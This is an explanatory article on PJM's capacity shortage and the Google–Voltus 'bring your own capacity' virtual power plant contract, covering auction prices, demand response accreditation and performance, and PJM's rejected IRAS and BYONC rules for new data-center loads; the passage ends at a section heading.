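# "Bring your own new capacity" contracts and the Google–Voltus virtual power plant in PJM

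## Capacity, virtual power plants and the shortage in PJM

In a "bring your own new capacity" contract, a large electricity user, usually a data center owner, pays for new capacity in the region where its demand will grow. Capacity is the ability to supply power or cut demand when the grid needs it. Google has such a contract with Voltus, a California company that pays homes and businesses to use less electricity at those times. The two companies agreed on 100 MW in June 2026 and announced an expansion to more than 1 GW that October. Google is the only data center developer Voltus has publicly named as a partner in this approach, as St. John reported in *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid* (2026).

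PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power markets for about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It has less capacity than its own standard requires for the years from June 2027 on, and the price it pays for capacity is about eleven times what it was in 2024/25.

### Energy, capacity and the auction

Power markets like PJM's trade energy and capacity separately. Energy is the electricity itself, which buyers pay for by the megawatt-hour, the output of one megawatt sustained for one hour. A capacity seller promises to have a certain number of megawatts ready whenever supply is tight, and is paid even if the grid never calls on them. An old gas turbine that runs thirty hours a year earns very little from energy, but the grid needs it if those are the hours when supply is tightest.

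The risk of a shortage comes mostly from high demand, and generator breakdowns add to it. On July 2, 2026, demand came within 1 GW of the 169,126 MW that PJM had forecast for an unusually severe summer, according to ReliabilityFirst, a body that oversees grid reliability in much of the region. That afternoon, 18,100 MW of generation was unavailable because of breakdowns, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800 MW. PJM therefore needs a reserve on top of the forecast peak. Its standard is to run short on no more than one day in ten years, and it estimates that meeting this standard in the year beginning June 2028 will take 20% more installed capacity than the forecast peak.

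PJM buys this capacity by auction for one delivery year at a time, which runs from June to May. Power plant owners and companies like Voltus offer megawatts at a price. PJM compares these offers with a demand curve, which sets how much it will pay for each additional megawatt, and the clearing price is where the two meet. Every seller whose offer PJM accepts receives that price, except in areas where transmission limits push the price higher. At the latest price of $325 per megawatt per day, one megawatt earns about $119,000 a year.

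PJM typically holds an auction more than three years before the delivery year, which gives developers some time to build. It held the last two on a compressed schedule, about 18 months ahead for 2027/28 and about 23 months ahead for 2028/29. Sellers can adjust their positions in smaller, later auctions.

The bill goes to load-serving entities, the utilities and retail suppliers that must secure capacity for their customers. PJM bases each one's obligation on its customers' share of peak demand. A factory that draws a lot of power on the hottest afternoon of one summer therefore raises its supplier's capacity charges for the following year, and the supplier normally passes them on. Some utilities stay out of the auction and secure their own capacity, and a supplier that has bought capacity through a private contract does not pay the clearing price on the load the contract covers.

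### From nominal megawatts to accredited ones

PJM multiplies a seller's megawatts by a rating that reflects how reliably that type of resource performs when the grid is short of power, and buys only the resulting amount. It calls this amount unforced capacity, or UCAP, though "accredited capacity" is a plainer name. *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* gives the current ratings. Demand response, meaning paid reductions in electricity use, is rated at 90%, nuclear plants at 96%, a simple gas turbine at 59%, a four-hour battery at 57%, and solar panels that track the sun at 7%. The solar rating is low mainly because so many of the hours with a high risk of shortage now fall in winter or after dark.

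Take a factory that draws 10 MW at the system peak and promises to come down to 4 MW when PJM calls. Leaving aside a small correction for losses in the wires:

- nominal capacity = 10 MW − 4 MW = 6 MW
- accredited capacity = 6 MW × 0.90 = 5.4 MW

A company needs about 111 MW of promised cuts, or about 175 MW of stand-alone four-hour batteries, to sell 100 MW of accredited capacity. If an announcement gives a figure in megawatts without saying whether it is accredited, readers can't tell how much capacity the company can sell.

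The rating also changes from year to year. The prices and quantities in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The rating is the accredited amount divided by the nominal amount, and the last column is the rating multiplied by the price.

| Delivery year | Clearing price ($/MW-day) | Demand response offered, nominal MW | Demand response offered, accredited MW | Implied rating | Income per nominal MW per day |
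|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 9,321 | 10,146 | 109% | $31 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 8,010 | 6,085 | 76% | $205 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 8,020 | 5,531 | 69% | $227 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 7,938 | 7,299 | 92% | $307 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 7,714 | 7,017 | 91% | $296 |

The 109% figure reflects the formula PJM used for demand response until 2025/26. The formula credited demand response for the reserves it made unnecessary, so a megawatt of promised cuts counted as slightly more than a megawatt.

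From 2026/27 to 2027/28, the clearing price barely changed and customers' nominal promises shrank by about 80 MW. Yet accredited demand response grew by nearly 1,800 MW, or almost a third, because PJM raised the rating from 69% to 92%. PJM (2025) attributed the change to longer availability and a new way of calculating winter peaks. Until then demand response had to answer only within set daytime and evening hours, but from June 2027 it must answer at any hour, which is a real improvement in the product. The rating could also fall, and a company that has promised a buyer a fixed amount of accredited capacity would then have to find more customers or come up short, a danger known as accreditation risk.

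### One afternoon of demand response

PJM distinguishes between customers who cut their electricity use when the energy price makes it worthwhile and customers who must cut it because someone has sold that reduction as capacity. Only the second group matters here, and it includes both "emergency" and "pre-emergency" resources. Emergency resources are backup generators whose permits let them run only during a declared grid emergency. All other resources in the group are pre-emergency.

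Heatmap's *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026) describes virtual power plants (VPPs) as collections of batteries, smart thermostats, heat pumps and similar devices that together cut, shift or supply electricity when the grid is under strain. Software coordinates the devices so that the grid operator can treat them as one resource. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that North America has roughly 2,000 VPPs totaling 37.5 GW. In PJM's capacity market, companies have in practice had to sell VPPs as demand response. The 2028/29 auction was the first that PJM opened to distributed energy resources as a separate category, which includes small generators connected directly to local distribution lines. PJM received no offers in that category.

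On June 24, 2025, for example, PJM called pre-emergency demand response across its whole territory. Pete Langbein, who runs demand response operations at PJM, gives the timetable in *Load Management Event Performance (Summer 2025) and Associated Next Steps* (Langbein, 2025).

At 1 p.m. PJM notified the companies whose customers need two hours' warning in the zones around Baltimore, Washington and Philadelphia and in Dominion's territory, most of it in Virginia. At 2 p.m. it notified the companies in the same zones whose customers need one hour. Both groups of customers had to reduce their electricity use by 3 p.m. PJM then extended the call in half-hour steps, first to New Jersey and the rest of eastern Pennsylvania and later to Ohio and Chicago, where reductions began at 4:30 p.m. It ended the call for all customers at 10 p.m.

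The sample notice in *Deploy All Resources Action (DARA)*, a PJM training presentation (Baker, 2026), is short. It lists the time of the declaration, the warning period, the zone, the product and the resource type. PJM sends the notice by email and as a machine-readable signal to aggregators, companies such as Voltus that enroll customers and sell their combined capacity. Each aggregator then has to get its customers to act. At a factory, that may mean a phone call and a foreman stopping a production line. In a VPP, software turns down the thermostats and discharges the batteries.

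PJM's operators cannot see most demand response as it happens. They decide how much to call from aggregators' estimates of how much their customers will cut, and the actual reduction is known only later, from meter data. For the July 2, 2026 heat wave, S&P Global reported preliminary demand response "performance" of about 6,113 MW, but PJM (2026) reports the same number as the reduction that aggregators expected, with the meter data for judging compliance not due until mid-September.

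A cut in electricity use is harder to measure than a power plant's output because a meter can't record electricity that wasn't used. *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education* (Langbein, 2025) describes PJM's two methods. For capacity, PJM compares the customer's metered load with the customer's share of the system peak. For energy, it compares metered load with a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used in that hour without the call to cut.

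Suppose the factory from the earlier example would have drawn only 7 MW on the afternoon of the call anyway, because one production line was down for maintenance. It drops to 4 MW, as promised. This meets its 6 MW capacity commitment in full but reduces demand on the grid by only 3 MW.

On June 24, aggregators and utilities had a nominal commitment of 4,053 MW and delivered an average reduction of 2,936 MW, or 72%, by the capacity measure. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, used the baseline instead in *Summer 2025 Demand Response Performance* (2025) and found 15,506 MWh of reductions, about 71% of the 21,963 MWh it had expected. PJM did not penalize the shortfall because its rules reserve non-performance penalties for a more severe kind of declared shortage.

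The customers who responded earned energy payments on top of their capacity payments. Each had an offer price on file, which PJM caps at $1,100 per MWh for customers who need two hours' notice, $1,425 for one hour and $1,849 for thirty minutes. The average offer that day was $1,134 per MWh, and the average market price of energy was $662. PJM paid the market price plus a top-up toward the offer price. The total came to $21.5 million, including $8.9 million in top-ups, and the money for the June events arrived with the September bill.

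### How aggregators earned their money

Days like that were rare. PJM called no demand response that counted toward its compliance record in the five delivery years from 2014/15 through 2018/19, and an aggregator that relied on energy payments would have gone out of business. Aggregators earned their income from capacity, which PJM pays for every day of the delivery year whether or not it calls on demand response.

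Under the usual arrangement before 2025, an aggregator gave PJM a plan before each auction for the megawatts it intended to sell, and one of its officers certified that it reasonably expected to deliver them. It did not need to have signed up every customer by then. If its offer cleared, it had until the start of the delivery year to register enough customers. PJM paid the clearing price to the aggregator, which kept part and passed the rest to the customers under private contracts. Most of PJM's demand response reaches the market through such independent companies, which are neither the local wires utility nor the customer's electricity supplier.

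An aggregator that registers too little capacity pays back the price of the missing capacity, plus a penalty of 20% of that price or $20 per MW-day, whichever is greater. At a capacity price of $325 per MW-day, the total charge is $390 per missing megawatt per day. The aggregator therefore bears the risk of not recruiting enough customers, while a customer can often sign up for a short period with little risk.

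The aggregator could not offer long-term price certainty because the auction sets prices one year at a time. The regional price ranged from $28.92 to $164.77 per megawatt-day over the seven delivery years from 2018/19 to 2024/25, then jumped to $269.92. One accredited megawatt earned about $10,600 in 2024/25 and about $98,500 the year after. As of early December 2026, prices are known only through May 2029. That may be enough for a cold-storage warehouse that only has to let its freezers drift by a few degrees, but it is weak support for a loan on a battery that should last well into the 2030s. Google's commitment through 2040 is meant to fill this gap.

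Demand response in PJM earned $523.6 million in 2025, up 240% in a year, and emergency demand response accounted for 88% of it, as Howland reported in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW* (2026). That growth rate implies about $154 million in 2024. Auction figures indicate that higher prices, rather than more flexible customers, caused nearly all of the increase. At the regional price, the demand response that cleared in the main auction would have earned about $49 million from June to December 2024 and about $350 million in the same months of 2025, even though the accredited quantity fell by about a quarter, partly because of the new rating method.

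The high price has not drawn in more supply so far either. Aggregators offered slightly fewer nominal megawatts for 2028/29 than for 2025/26, even though the two auctions in between both cleared at the highest price the rules allowed. St. John reports that Dana Guernsey, the chief executive of Voltus, believes customers will make significant investments, especially in batteries, if they can count on more than a decade of revenue. On that view, the length of the contract matters more than the price. But the figures would look the same if the willing customers had mostly signed up years ago, or if the new requirement to respond at any hour had deterred some of them. The auction data do not show which explanation is right, and the explanations have very different implications for how much new capacity a long contract can buy.

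### Why PJM is short

For most of its history, PJM's capacity auction bought more capacity than PJM needed. The auction for 2027/28, held in December 2025, was the first to miss the reliability requirement since PJM created the auction in 2007. PJM (2025) at first put the gap at 6,623 MW of accredited capacity and later restated it as about 6,516 MW. The auction for 2028/29, whose results came out in July 2026, fell short by 6,831 MW and left PJM with a reserve margin of 14.7% instead of 20%. With thinner reserves, PJM will have to call on demand response on more afternoons, though the shortfall does not necessarily mean blackouts in 2028.

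PJM forecasts that peak demand will rise by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for roughly 30 GW of that, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. PJM's board has warned of about 70 GW of new large loads by 2038. These forecasts have a wide margin of error because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site. PJM uses the forecast to set how much capacity it must buy, so an unfinished data center can raise this year's auction price for households in states such as Ohio.

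Supply has not kept up with demand. About 15 GW of generation has retired in the region since 2022, and the latest auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones. In August 2026 PJM accepted 715 projects, with a combined 201.5 GW, for connection studies, and another 51 GW already had signed connection agreements. Many of the projects with agreements are not being built, or are being built slowly, because they lack state permits and equipment. PJM concluded in its inquiry into the first shortfall that faster paperwork could not make up for the time that permitting and construction take. A VPP needs no connection study for a thermostat, which is a large part of its appeal to a company that needs capacity quickly.

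Between the two auctions, the accredited capacity on offer rose by 3,447 MW, with much of the increase coming from better ratings for existing plants. The shortfall hardly changed because the requirement also rose, by about 3,600 MW. More than half of that rise came from a change in a conversion factor, while forecast load grew by only 1,374.5 MW.

Normally, the price would rise until someone added supply or cut demand. Instead, PJM, the governors of its states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, agreed on a price cap and floor for four auctions. The last three auctions all cleared at the cap: $329.17, $333.44 and $325 per MW-day. PJM estimates that without the cap, the 2028/29 price would have been $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago. The capacity sold would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion,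 an increase of $13.3 billion for an additional 77 MW.

On those numbers, the cap appears to save customers a lot of money, at least for one year, but the simulation reuses offers that sellers made knowing the cap was in place. PJM acknowledges in its report that a cap can reduce investment and therefore supply. Sellers who expect $325 for many years may not build capacity that they would have built if they expected $555.

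Even at the capped price, a 10 MW industrial customer would probably pay about $70,000 a month for capacity in 2028, up from about $6,000 in 2024, according to a social media post by Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy, reported by Utility Dive. The market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions to data centers, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). That share depends on a guess about what the price would have been without data centers, but the sum is large enough to have made who pays for them the main political question in the region's power market.

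To address the gap, PJM planned a one-off purchase of new capacity for the autumn of 2026, on terms of up to 15 years, but postponed it after FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In October, FERC rejected a separate plan that would have made new large loads bring their own capacity or accept cuts before other customers. The next regular auction, for 2029/30, was still due in December when *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported on November 19 that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to delay the auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

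## The first contract, September 2025 to June 2026

On September 30, 2025, Voltus launched Bring Your Own Capacity (BYOC), a trademarked product for companies that want to connect large new loads to the grid. Buyers pay Voltus to build a virtual power plant in the region where they need capacity, and the utility that will serve the new load gets the accredited megawatts. Voltus launched the product with Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which develops sites for gigawatt-scale data centers. Voltus (2025) told developers that if they brought their own capacity, utilities could approve their projects years ahead of schedule.

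### The gap before new power plants arrive

Guernsey told Latitude Media that BYOC should help data centers through the capacity shortage between 2025 and the early 2030s. She said that week on the outlet's podcast, *Catalyst*, that equipment for new gas-fired plants is back-ordered until about 2030. If all the load in PJM's 2025 forecast appears, the summer peak will rise by 16 GW by 2028 and another 30 GW by 2032, according to US Energy Storage Coalition figures in Energy-Storage.news' *Google signs 100MW distributed energy resource VPP agreement with Voltus for PJM*.

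Cloverleaf's plans in Wisconsin show why a developer might pay for this. St. John reports in *Can crowdsourcing help solve the data-center power crunch?* that the company's flagship site there could draw up to 3.5 GW by the end of 2030. Brian Janous, a former Microsoft energy executive who founded Cloverleaf in 2024, said that if a utility told him to come back in seven years, once it had finished its next gas plant, he would go somewhere else. If Voltus could supply capacity within months, the utility might be able to connect him sooner. Janous thinks developers would pay more than today's high capacity prices to get power faster.

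Cloverleaf had already worked out a tariff with the local utility, We Energies, under which Cloverleaf pays for the new resources its site needs. Janous said these could include VPPs, but the details are confidential. At the launch, Guernsey declined to name any data center that would use BYOC.

Long before BYOC, utilities were buying capacity through private contracts with sellers to reduce what they needed from the market, and large industrial companies were using similar contracts to protect themselves from volatile prices. In those deals, the party that receives the capacity also pays for it. Guernsey calls BYOC "trilateral" because the data center pays, Voltus builds the VPP, and the utility receives the capacity without paying Voltus.

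Google had already done something similar with power plants. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to transfer accredited capacity to Indiana Michigan Power, a utility in PJM, from renewable energy projects that Google had under contract. The transfer would offset some of the capacity needed for a $2 billion data center in Fort Wayne. Guernsey told St. John that Google could just as easily have used VPPs.

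BYOC also gives utilities a reason to cooperate. Guernsey acknowledged that many had seen demand response as "eating their lunch," since regulated utilities earn returns on the equipment they build. A utility that receives capacity through BYOC can accept a large new customer without buying as much capacity itself.

The product doesn't help a data center whose problem is a local power line or substation. Johannes Pfeifenberger, a grid-planning expert at the consultancy Brattle, pointed out to St. John that customers scattered across a region can't relieve the equipment at one connection point. Guernsey agreed that BYOC works only where the problem is a shortage of capacity.

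It is also small compared with the projects it is supposed to help. In October 2025 Voltus was adding about a gigawatt a year across North America, and Guernsey said it could usually offer "a couple hundred megawatts" in a given territory by 2027 or 2028. Two hundred megawatts would cover about 6% of the Wisconsin site at full size. Early projects would build on resources Voltus already had in an area, because adding to a small VPP is easier than starting one.

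Voltus sets its price below what the data center would otherwise pay for capacity. A buyer whose only alternative is a new gas plant might therefore pay far more than it costs Voltus to recruit a warehouse. Voltus could pass some of the difference on to participants, which would attract more of them, and Guernsey told Latitude Media that more money would let Voltus do more. But this pricing method doesn't determine how much of the difference Voltus keeps.

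### What Google and Voltus agreed

Google became the first named BYOC customer on June 2, 2026. Voltus (2026) announced a three-year agreement under which Google funds a VPP in PJM. Each year, Voltus assembles up to 100 MW of batteries, thermostats and other flexible equipment from homes and businesses, and pays the owners who take part. Latitude Media reported that the VPPs would start operating in 2027. Guernsey told Heatmap that by October 2026 the first phase had more capacity lined up than it needed.

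"Up to 100 MW each year" could mean 100 MW that stays in place for three years, or another 100 MW added every year, for a total of 300 MW. Google's *We've signed a first-of-its-kind agreement with Voltus* favors the first reading, because it describes the deal as a three-year agreement for up to 100 MW. The companies did not say whether the three years start at the signing or at the first delivery in 2027.

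It is also slightly unclear whether the 100 MW is accredited or nominal capacity. Voltus's subheading refers to 100 MW of accredited capacity, but the text below it refers to 100 MW of distributed resources. If the figure is nominal, the utility can count only 90 MW at PJM's current rating. The figure is more likely to be accredited, since Voltus sells BYOC as market-accredited capacity. "Up to" also makes 100 MW a maximum, and the companies have not published a minimum.

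They have not published a price either, but at the auction clearing prices for 2027/28 and 2028/29, 100 MW of accredited capacity is worth about $12 million a year. That would be about $36 million over three years if prices stayed near that level. Google probably pays more, since Latitude Media describes BYOC as selling capacity outside the market at a higher value.

Even at twice the auction price, the three-year total would be about 0.3% of the $25 billion that Google committed in 2025 to spend on data centers and AI infrastructure in PJM over two years. Microgrid Knowledge's *Google Signs 100-MW Virtual Power Plant Deal with Voltus* reports that commitment. The 100 MW was also only about 1% of the 8.1 GW that Voltus managed at the time.

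At the launch, Guernsey argued that a price signal lasting five to ten years would let Voltus finance more energy storage. This contract lasts only three years, which is little help in financing a battery. A short contract is better suited to equipment that people already own, such as thermostats, refrigeration and factory machinery.

The June agreement was probably most useful as a trial of the contract itself. Voltus called it an "initial phase" and said the companies wanted to create a blueprint that other large electricity users could copy. Four months later, the two companies extended the commitment through 2040.

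### The money, the capacity and the obligations

*It's BYOCapacity, not BYOGeneration* (Wang 2026) describes how Voltus sets up a BYOC deal, based on a session Guernsey gave for clients of the research firm Sightline Climate. Voltus first works out whether the utility is short of capacity across a wide area or has a local problem, and how much flexible load is nearby. It then checks how the regional market defines capacity, which is relatively easy in PJM because the rules already exist. After that, it assembles the VPP, submits it for accreditation and transfers the accredited capacity.

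Google pays Voltus, which has to find customers, run the software that controls their equipment and measure what they do. At commercial sites, Voltus often installs its own device on top of the utility meter to get data in real time. Jigar Shah, former head of the US Department of Energy's loan office, has said that Voltus spends thousands of dollars on such equipment at every commercial site. Homes are harder to measure because many utilities make it difficult for anyone, even the household, to get data from their smart meters.

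Voltus also works through companies that already have residential customers. In February 2026, Octopus Energy US agreed to supply it with groups of home devices in PJM and other markets, Latitude Media reported. In August, Sunrun, the largest US provider of home batteries, agreed to supply Voltus with capacity for BYOC deals in PJM and in MISO, the neighboring grid region to the west, according to CleanTechnica's *Sunrun to Supply Voltus with Energy Capacity for AI Hyperscaler Agreements* (2026). Households in these arrangements may deal only with Sunrun or Octopus, which presumably keep part of the money.

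Participants receive the rest as direct payments or as credits on their electricity bills. Microgrid Knowledge reports that Voltus paid its customers about $250 million in 2025. That is about $31,000 for each megawatt of the 8.1 GW it managed in mid-2026. This average is a poor guide to what a home or business will earn from Google's contract, because it covers every market in which Voltus operates, many of them with lower capacity prices than PJM, and because it divides 2025 payments by a portfolio that had grown by mid-2026.

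Capacity moves in the opposite direction. Each participant promises to cut its demand, Voltus combines the promises, PJM accredits the total, and Voltus transfers the accredited megawatts to the load-serving entity. The table shows each party's position. Its payment details come from the June announcement, and its description of the load-serving entity's role comes from Voltus's general description of BYOC. The ownership entries are partly inferred.

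| Party | Owns | Owes | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating home or business | The battery, thermostat or machinery, unless it leases the equipment | A cut in demand, or power from a battery, when Voltus calls | Payments or bill credits |
| Voltus | Its software, its metering devices and its contracts with participants | Accredited capacity under the contract, performance to PJM, and payments to participants | Google's funding |
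| Google | Its data centers, and probably none of the equipment in the VPP | Funding for three years | Capacity it can point to when a utility asks how the grid will meet its new demand |
| Load-serving entity | The right to count the megawatts, once Voltus transfers them | Enough capacity for all its customers, including any Google data center it serves | The capacity, without paying Voltus |

Voltus appears to carry most of the risk of falling short. Caroline Golin, formerly Google's head of global energy, has said Voltus was the only supplier in PJM willing to take on accreditation risk. If PJM lowered its rating for demand response from 90% to 80%, Voltus would have to raise its promised cuts from 111 MW to 125 MW to keep delivering 100 MW of accredited capacity. The companies have not disclosed what Google gets back if Voltus can't find the extra customers, or what happens to the utility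 that was relying on that capacity.

They have also left out a payment that could be as large as the contract. A data center normally pays for capacity through its electricity bill. If Voltus gives Google's supplier 100 MW at no charge, the supplier saves about $12 million a year at the current auction price. The supplier could pass that saving on to Google, which would then pay Voltus instead of paying for the same capacity in the auction. It could also keep charging Google as before and use the saving to lower other customers' bills, in which case Google would pay for the capacity twice.

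The VPP reduces other customers' demand and does not send electricity to Google's buildings. If PJM calls on it one July afternoon, a cold-storage warehouse in New Jersey might let its freezers warm by a few degrees while several thousand homes turn down their air conditioning. Total demand in PJM would be about 100 MW lower than otherwise, so the grid would be less likely to run short. A Google data center in Virginia would still draw the same power from the grid and buy it from the same supplier.

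The VPP could not supply a data center. A data center that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876,000 MWh a year. If PJM called on the VPP for 30 hours in a year, the cuts in demand would come to about 3,000 MWh, or 0.3% of that. Google still needs power plants to run its computers all year, because the contract covers only the few hours when PJM might not have enough plants to meet demand.

### How the megawatts can count in PJM

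PJM and the utility can count the cut in demand on that July afternoon in several ways. The method doesn't change the size of the cut, but it determines who gets the benefit. For example, a utility might already have to secure 5,000 MW of accredited capacity and then sign up a data center that adds 100 MW to its obligation.

If Voltus sold the 100 MW in PJM's auction as usual, Google's contract would add to the clearing price or guarantee a minimum. The 100 MW would join the pool that PJM buys for everybody. Google would have helped supply the region, but the utility would still have to pay for 5,100 MW.

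PJM held its main auction for 2027/28, the agreement's first year, in December 2025, six months before Google and Voltus announced the agreement. Voltus would therefore have to sell that year's capacity in one of the smaller auctions that follow, unless it had already sold the megawatts before recruiting the customers, as PJM's rules allowed.

**Transfer to the load-serving entity.** In Guernsey's account of BYOC, Voltus transfers the accredited megawatts to the utility, which counts them toward its own capacity obligation. The utility then has to pay for only 5,000 MW from other sources. If it has opted out of the auction, it can include the 100 MW in the plan that shows PJM how it will cover its customers. If it takes part, PJM still buys capacity for the utility's whole load, and the 100 MW offset part of the bill.

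Location can limit the value of a transfer. PJM accredits demand response wherever it is, as Wang notes, but because of transmission limits, demand cuts in Chicago may do little for a utility that is short of capacity in Virginia. In Guernsey's own example, Voltus builds the VPP in the same zone as the data center. The June announcement mentions only PJM as a whole.

**A lower load forecast.** PJM could also leave the 100 MW out of its demand forecast and so never buy capacity to cover it. The utility's obligation would stay at 5,000 MW. *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers* (Walsh, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of this to state regulators. Planners would estimate how much capacity the system needs without flexibility, then how much of that need flexible loads can remove. The proposal concerns data centers that commit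 to cutting their own demand, but the same arithmetic would work for cuts that a data center pays others to make.

To lower a demand forecast, a forecaster has to believe that the cuts will happen year after year, which is hard to justify with a three-year contract. The same megawatt also can't count both as lower demand and as supply. If PJM took 100 MW off its forecast and then bought the same 100 MW from Voltus as capacity, it would expect to have 100 MW more than it had.

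Of these routes, Voltus has publicly described the transfer. Guernsey explained it at the launch, and Latitude Media repeated it when reporting the Google deal in June. But neither company's June announcement names a load-serving entity or explains how the megawatts will count. Wang is less specific, writing that the capacity goes "to the data center or its utility." In October, St. John reported that Google had still not given details of how the VPP would reduce the impact of particular data centers.

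The emphasis on accredited capacity makes the forecast route unlikely. A transfer is the best guess because BYOC was designed for transfers, but an auction sale plus a payment from Google would also fit everything the companies announced in June.

### Why Google pays others to cut demand

Google sometimes reduces demand at its own data centers, but Amanda Peterson Corio, its global head of data center energy, told Utility Dive that paying other customers to shift their use is often faster and more cost-effective. A data center contains chips worth billions of dollars that are useful to Google's customers only while running, whereas a warehouse loses very little by delaying its cooling for three hours.

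Google has more experience than most companies with the alternative, reducing its own data centers' demand. Since 2023 it has experimented with moving computing tasks to other times and places to help the grid. In March 2026 Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) that the company's long-term energy contracts with US utilities now included 1 GW of data center demand response. When a utility needs relief, Google limits or postpones some of the machine learning work in its data centers.

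The utilities are Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy in Michigan. The DTE deal includes 350 MW of demand response for a proposed 1 GW campus. Under these agreements, Google cuts its own demand, usually in return for a quicker connection to the grid. The gigawatt it later agreed to fund through Voltus is separate and comes from paying other people to cut their demand.

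Whether idle chips cost more than capacity depends on how long they sit idle. Suppose a megawatt of data center, chips included, costs $40 million and has to pay for itself in five years. Each idle hour then costs about $900. A year of accredited capacity costs about $119,000 per megawatt at the latest auction price, as much as roughly 130 idle hours.

A Duke University study that Wang cites found that the US grid could fit large amounts of new load if that load cut its demand for about 22 hours a year. At $900 an hour, those cuts would cost Google about $20,000 per megawatt each year, far less than buying capacity. Walsh and colleagues suggest that utilities should be able to call on a flexible load for at least 2% of the year, or about 175 hours. If a utility used all 175 hours, the idle time would cost Google about $160,000 per megawatt, and paying someone else to cut demand would be cheaper.

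So the cost of the hardware alone doesn't settle the question in Corio's favor. Her argument is stronger if the chips earn much more per hour than they cost, which is plausible when customers are waiting for computing power. It is also stronger for work that can't stop. Google can pause model training more easily than a search engine, and Corio allowed that some training could be flexible. Guernsey's experience with other data center owners also supports her argument. Guernsey told Sightline's clients that Voltus can control AI computing loads, but that most customers have little interest in letting it do so.

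Google's own flexibility is also limited, because Terrell writes that a given data center can be only so flexible and that the option will exist only at certain locations. Of the utilities that have signed such contracts with Google, only Indiana Michigan Power is in PJM. A VPP can add to the flexibility of Google's own data centers in the region, and Google can buy one without changing how a data center schedules its work.

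Supporters of VPPs have also argued that grid operators can rely on them more than on data centers. Latitude Media reported concerns among market analysts that PJM cannot physically shut off a data center that fails to cut its demand as promised. A company as rich as Google might pay the penalty and keep its computers running, while a VPP has less money and so more reason to respond. This argument depends on PJM penalizing failures to respond, but PJM imposed no penalties when demand response fell short in June 2025.

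## What PJM proposed to count as new capacity, and what regulators rejected

In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve rules for data centers that opened after June 1, 2027 without bringing enough new capacity. In a shortage, they would have had to cut their demand before PJM called on demand response. PJM called this requirement Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS). It called the capacity that would exempt a data center Bring Your Own New Capacity (BYONC). A VPP could qualify, which would have given contracts like Google's a legal purpose. FERC rejected both IRAS and BYONC on October 9, less than two weeks before Google and Voltus announced their expansion.

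BYONC is easy to confuse with BYOC, the product Voltus sells. Capacity bought through BYOC would still have had to pass PJM's tests to count as BYONC.

### Principles, a pledge and eleven failed proposals

The rulemaking began on January 16, 2026, when the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, and 13 governors issued a statement of principles for PJM. They wanted a one-off purchase of new capacity, protection for households from rising capacity prices, and a reformed capacity market. The same day, PJM's board announced its own plan, then called "Connect and Manage." The plan would let data centers connect before the region had enough capacity for them, but they would have to reduce demand when supply ran short.

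The White House launched the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4 and widened it in July. Data center companies that sign it promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation their sites need, pay its full cost, and negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and state governments. In its August 13 letter to FERC, PJM (2026) lists 38 data center companies that had signed, including Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

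Signers of the pledge commit to building, or buying from, "new or otherwise additive power plants." Read literally, that excludes a VPP made of thermostats and factory machinery, though a home battery is less clear-cut. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy*, a summary from July 27, is broader and says large loads could bring new supply, demand response or distributed energy resources. PJM cited the pledge in support of this rule, even though a data center could satisfy the rule without any power plant. The broader rule makes sense if the aim is to get through the hours of shortage, but the pledge also covers the electricity that a data center uses over the year, and a VPP supplies almost none of that.

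PJM's members voted on 11 proposals for the rule on June 30. None won two-thirds support, so the board chose its own version four weeks later. Data center companies had told PJM that they could not complete contracts for new capacity until they knew the IRAS rules, but Google signed its first contract with Voltus without waiting for the rules.

### The order of the cuts

The rules covered any "new large load," meaning a site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that entered service after June 1, 2027. Expansions counted too, so if a 30 MW site grew to 60 MW after that date, the additional 30 MW would be new large load.

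PJM's operators can change the sequence in an emergency, but in a typical shortage they would have:

1. run all available generation and called on customers who cut demand in response to energy prices;
2. stopped exports that had no guaranteed transmission service;
3. reduced customers who had chosen interruptible transmission service;
4. ordered IRAS reductions;
5. called pre-emergency demand response, and then emergency demand response;
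6. ordered utilities to disconnect other customers, as a last resort.

IRAS, the new step, would have come before demand response. PJM argued that using demand response first would shield data centers from cuts and give them less reason to bring capacity. Data centers without BYONC would therefore have reduced their demand before PJM called on a VPP in New Jersey.

PJM planned to tell each local utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would decide whose demand to reduce under rules approved by its state. In the July summary, PJM gave utilities ten minutes to complete the reduction, while demand response customers get 30 minutes to two hours. A data center could keep its computers running by switching to its backup generators, where its permits allowed.

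PJM also proposed to pay it an hourly credit at half the rate used in the most severe emergencies. Other customers in the zone would fund the credit. States would settle the details, including whether a data center that had signed the pledge should give up the payment.

Starting with the capacity auction for 2029/30, the plan would also have left new large loads without BYONC out of the demand curve. PJM would no longer have bought capacity for them, and their demand would not have raised the price for everyone else. If a data center brought BYONC, its demand would have returned to the curve and its new capacity would have entered the auction.

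### Which homes and businesses counted as new

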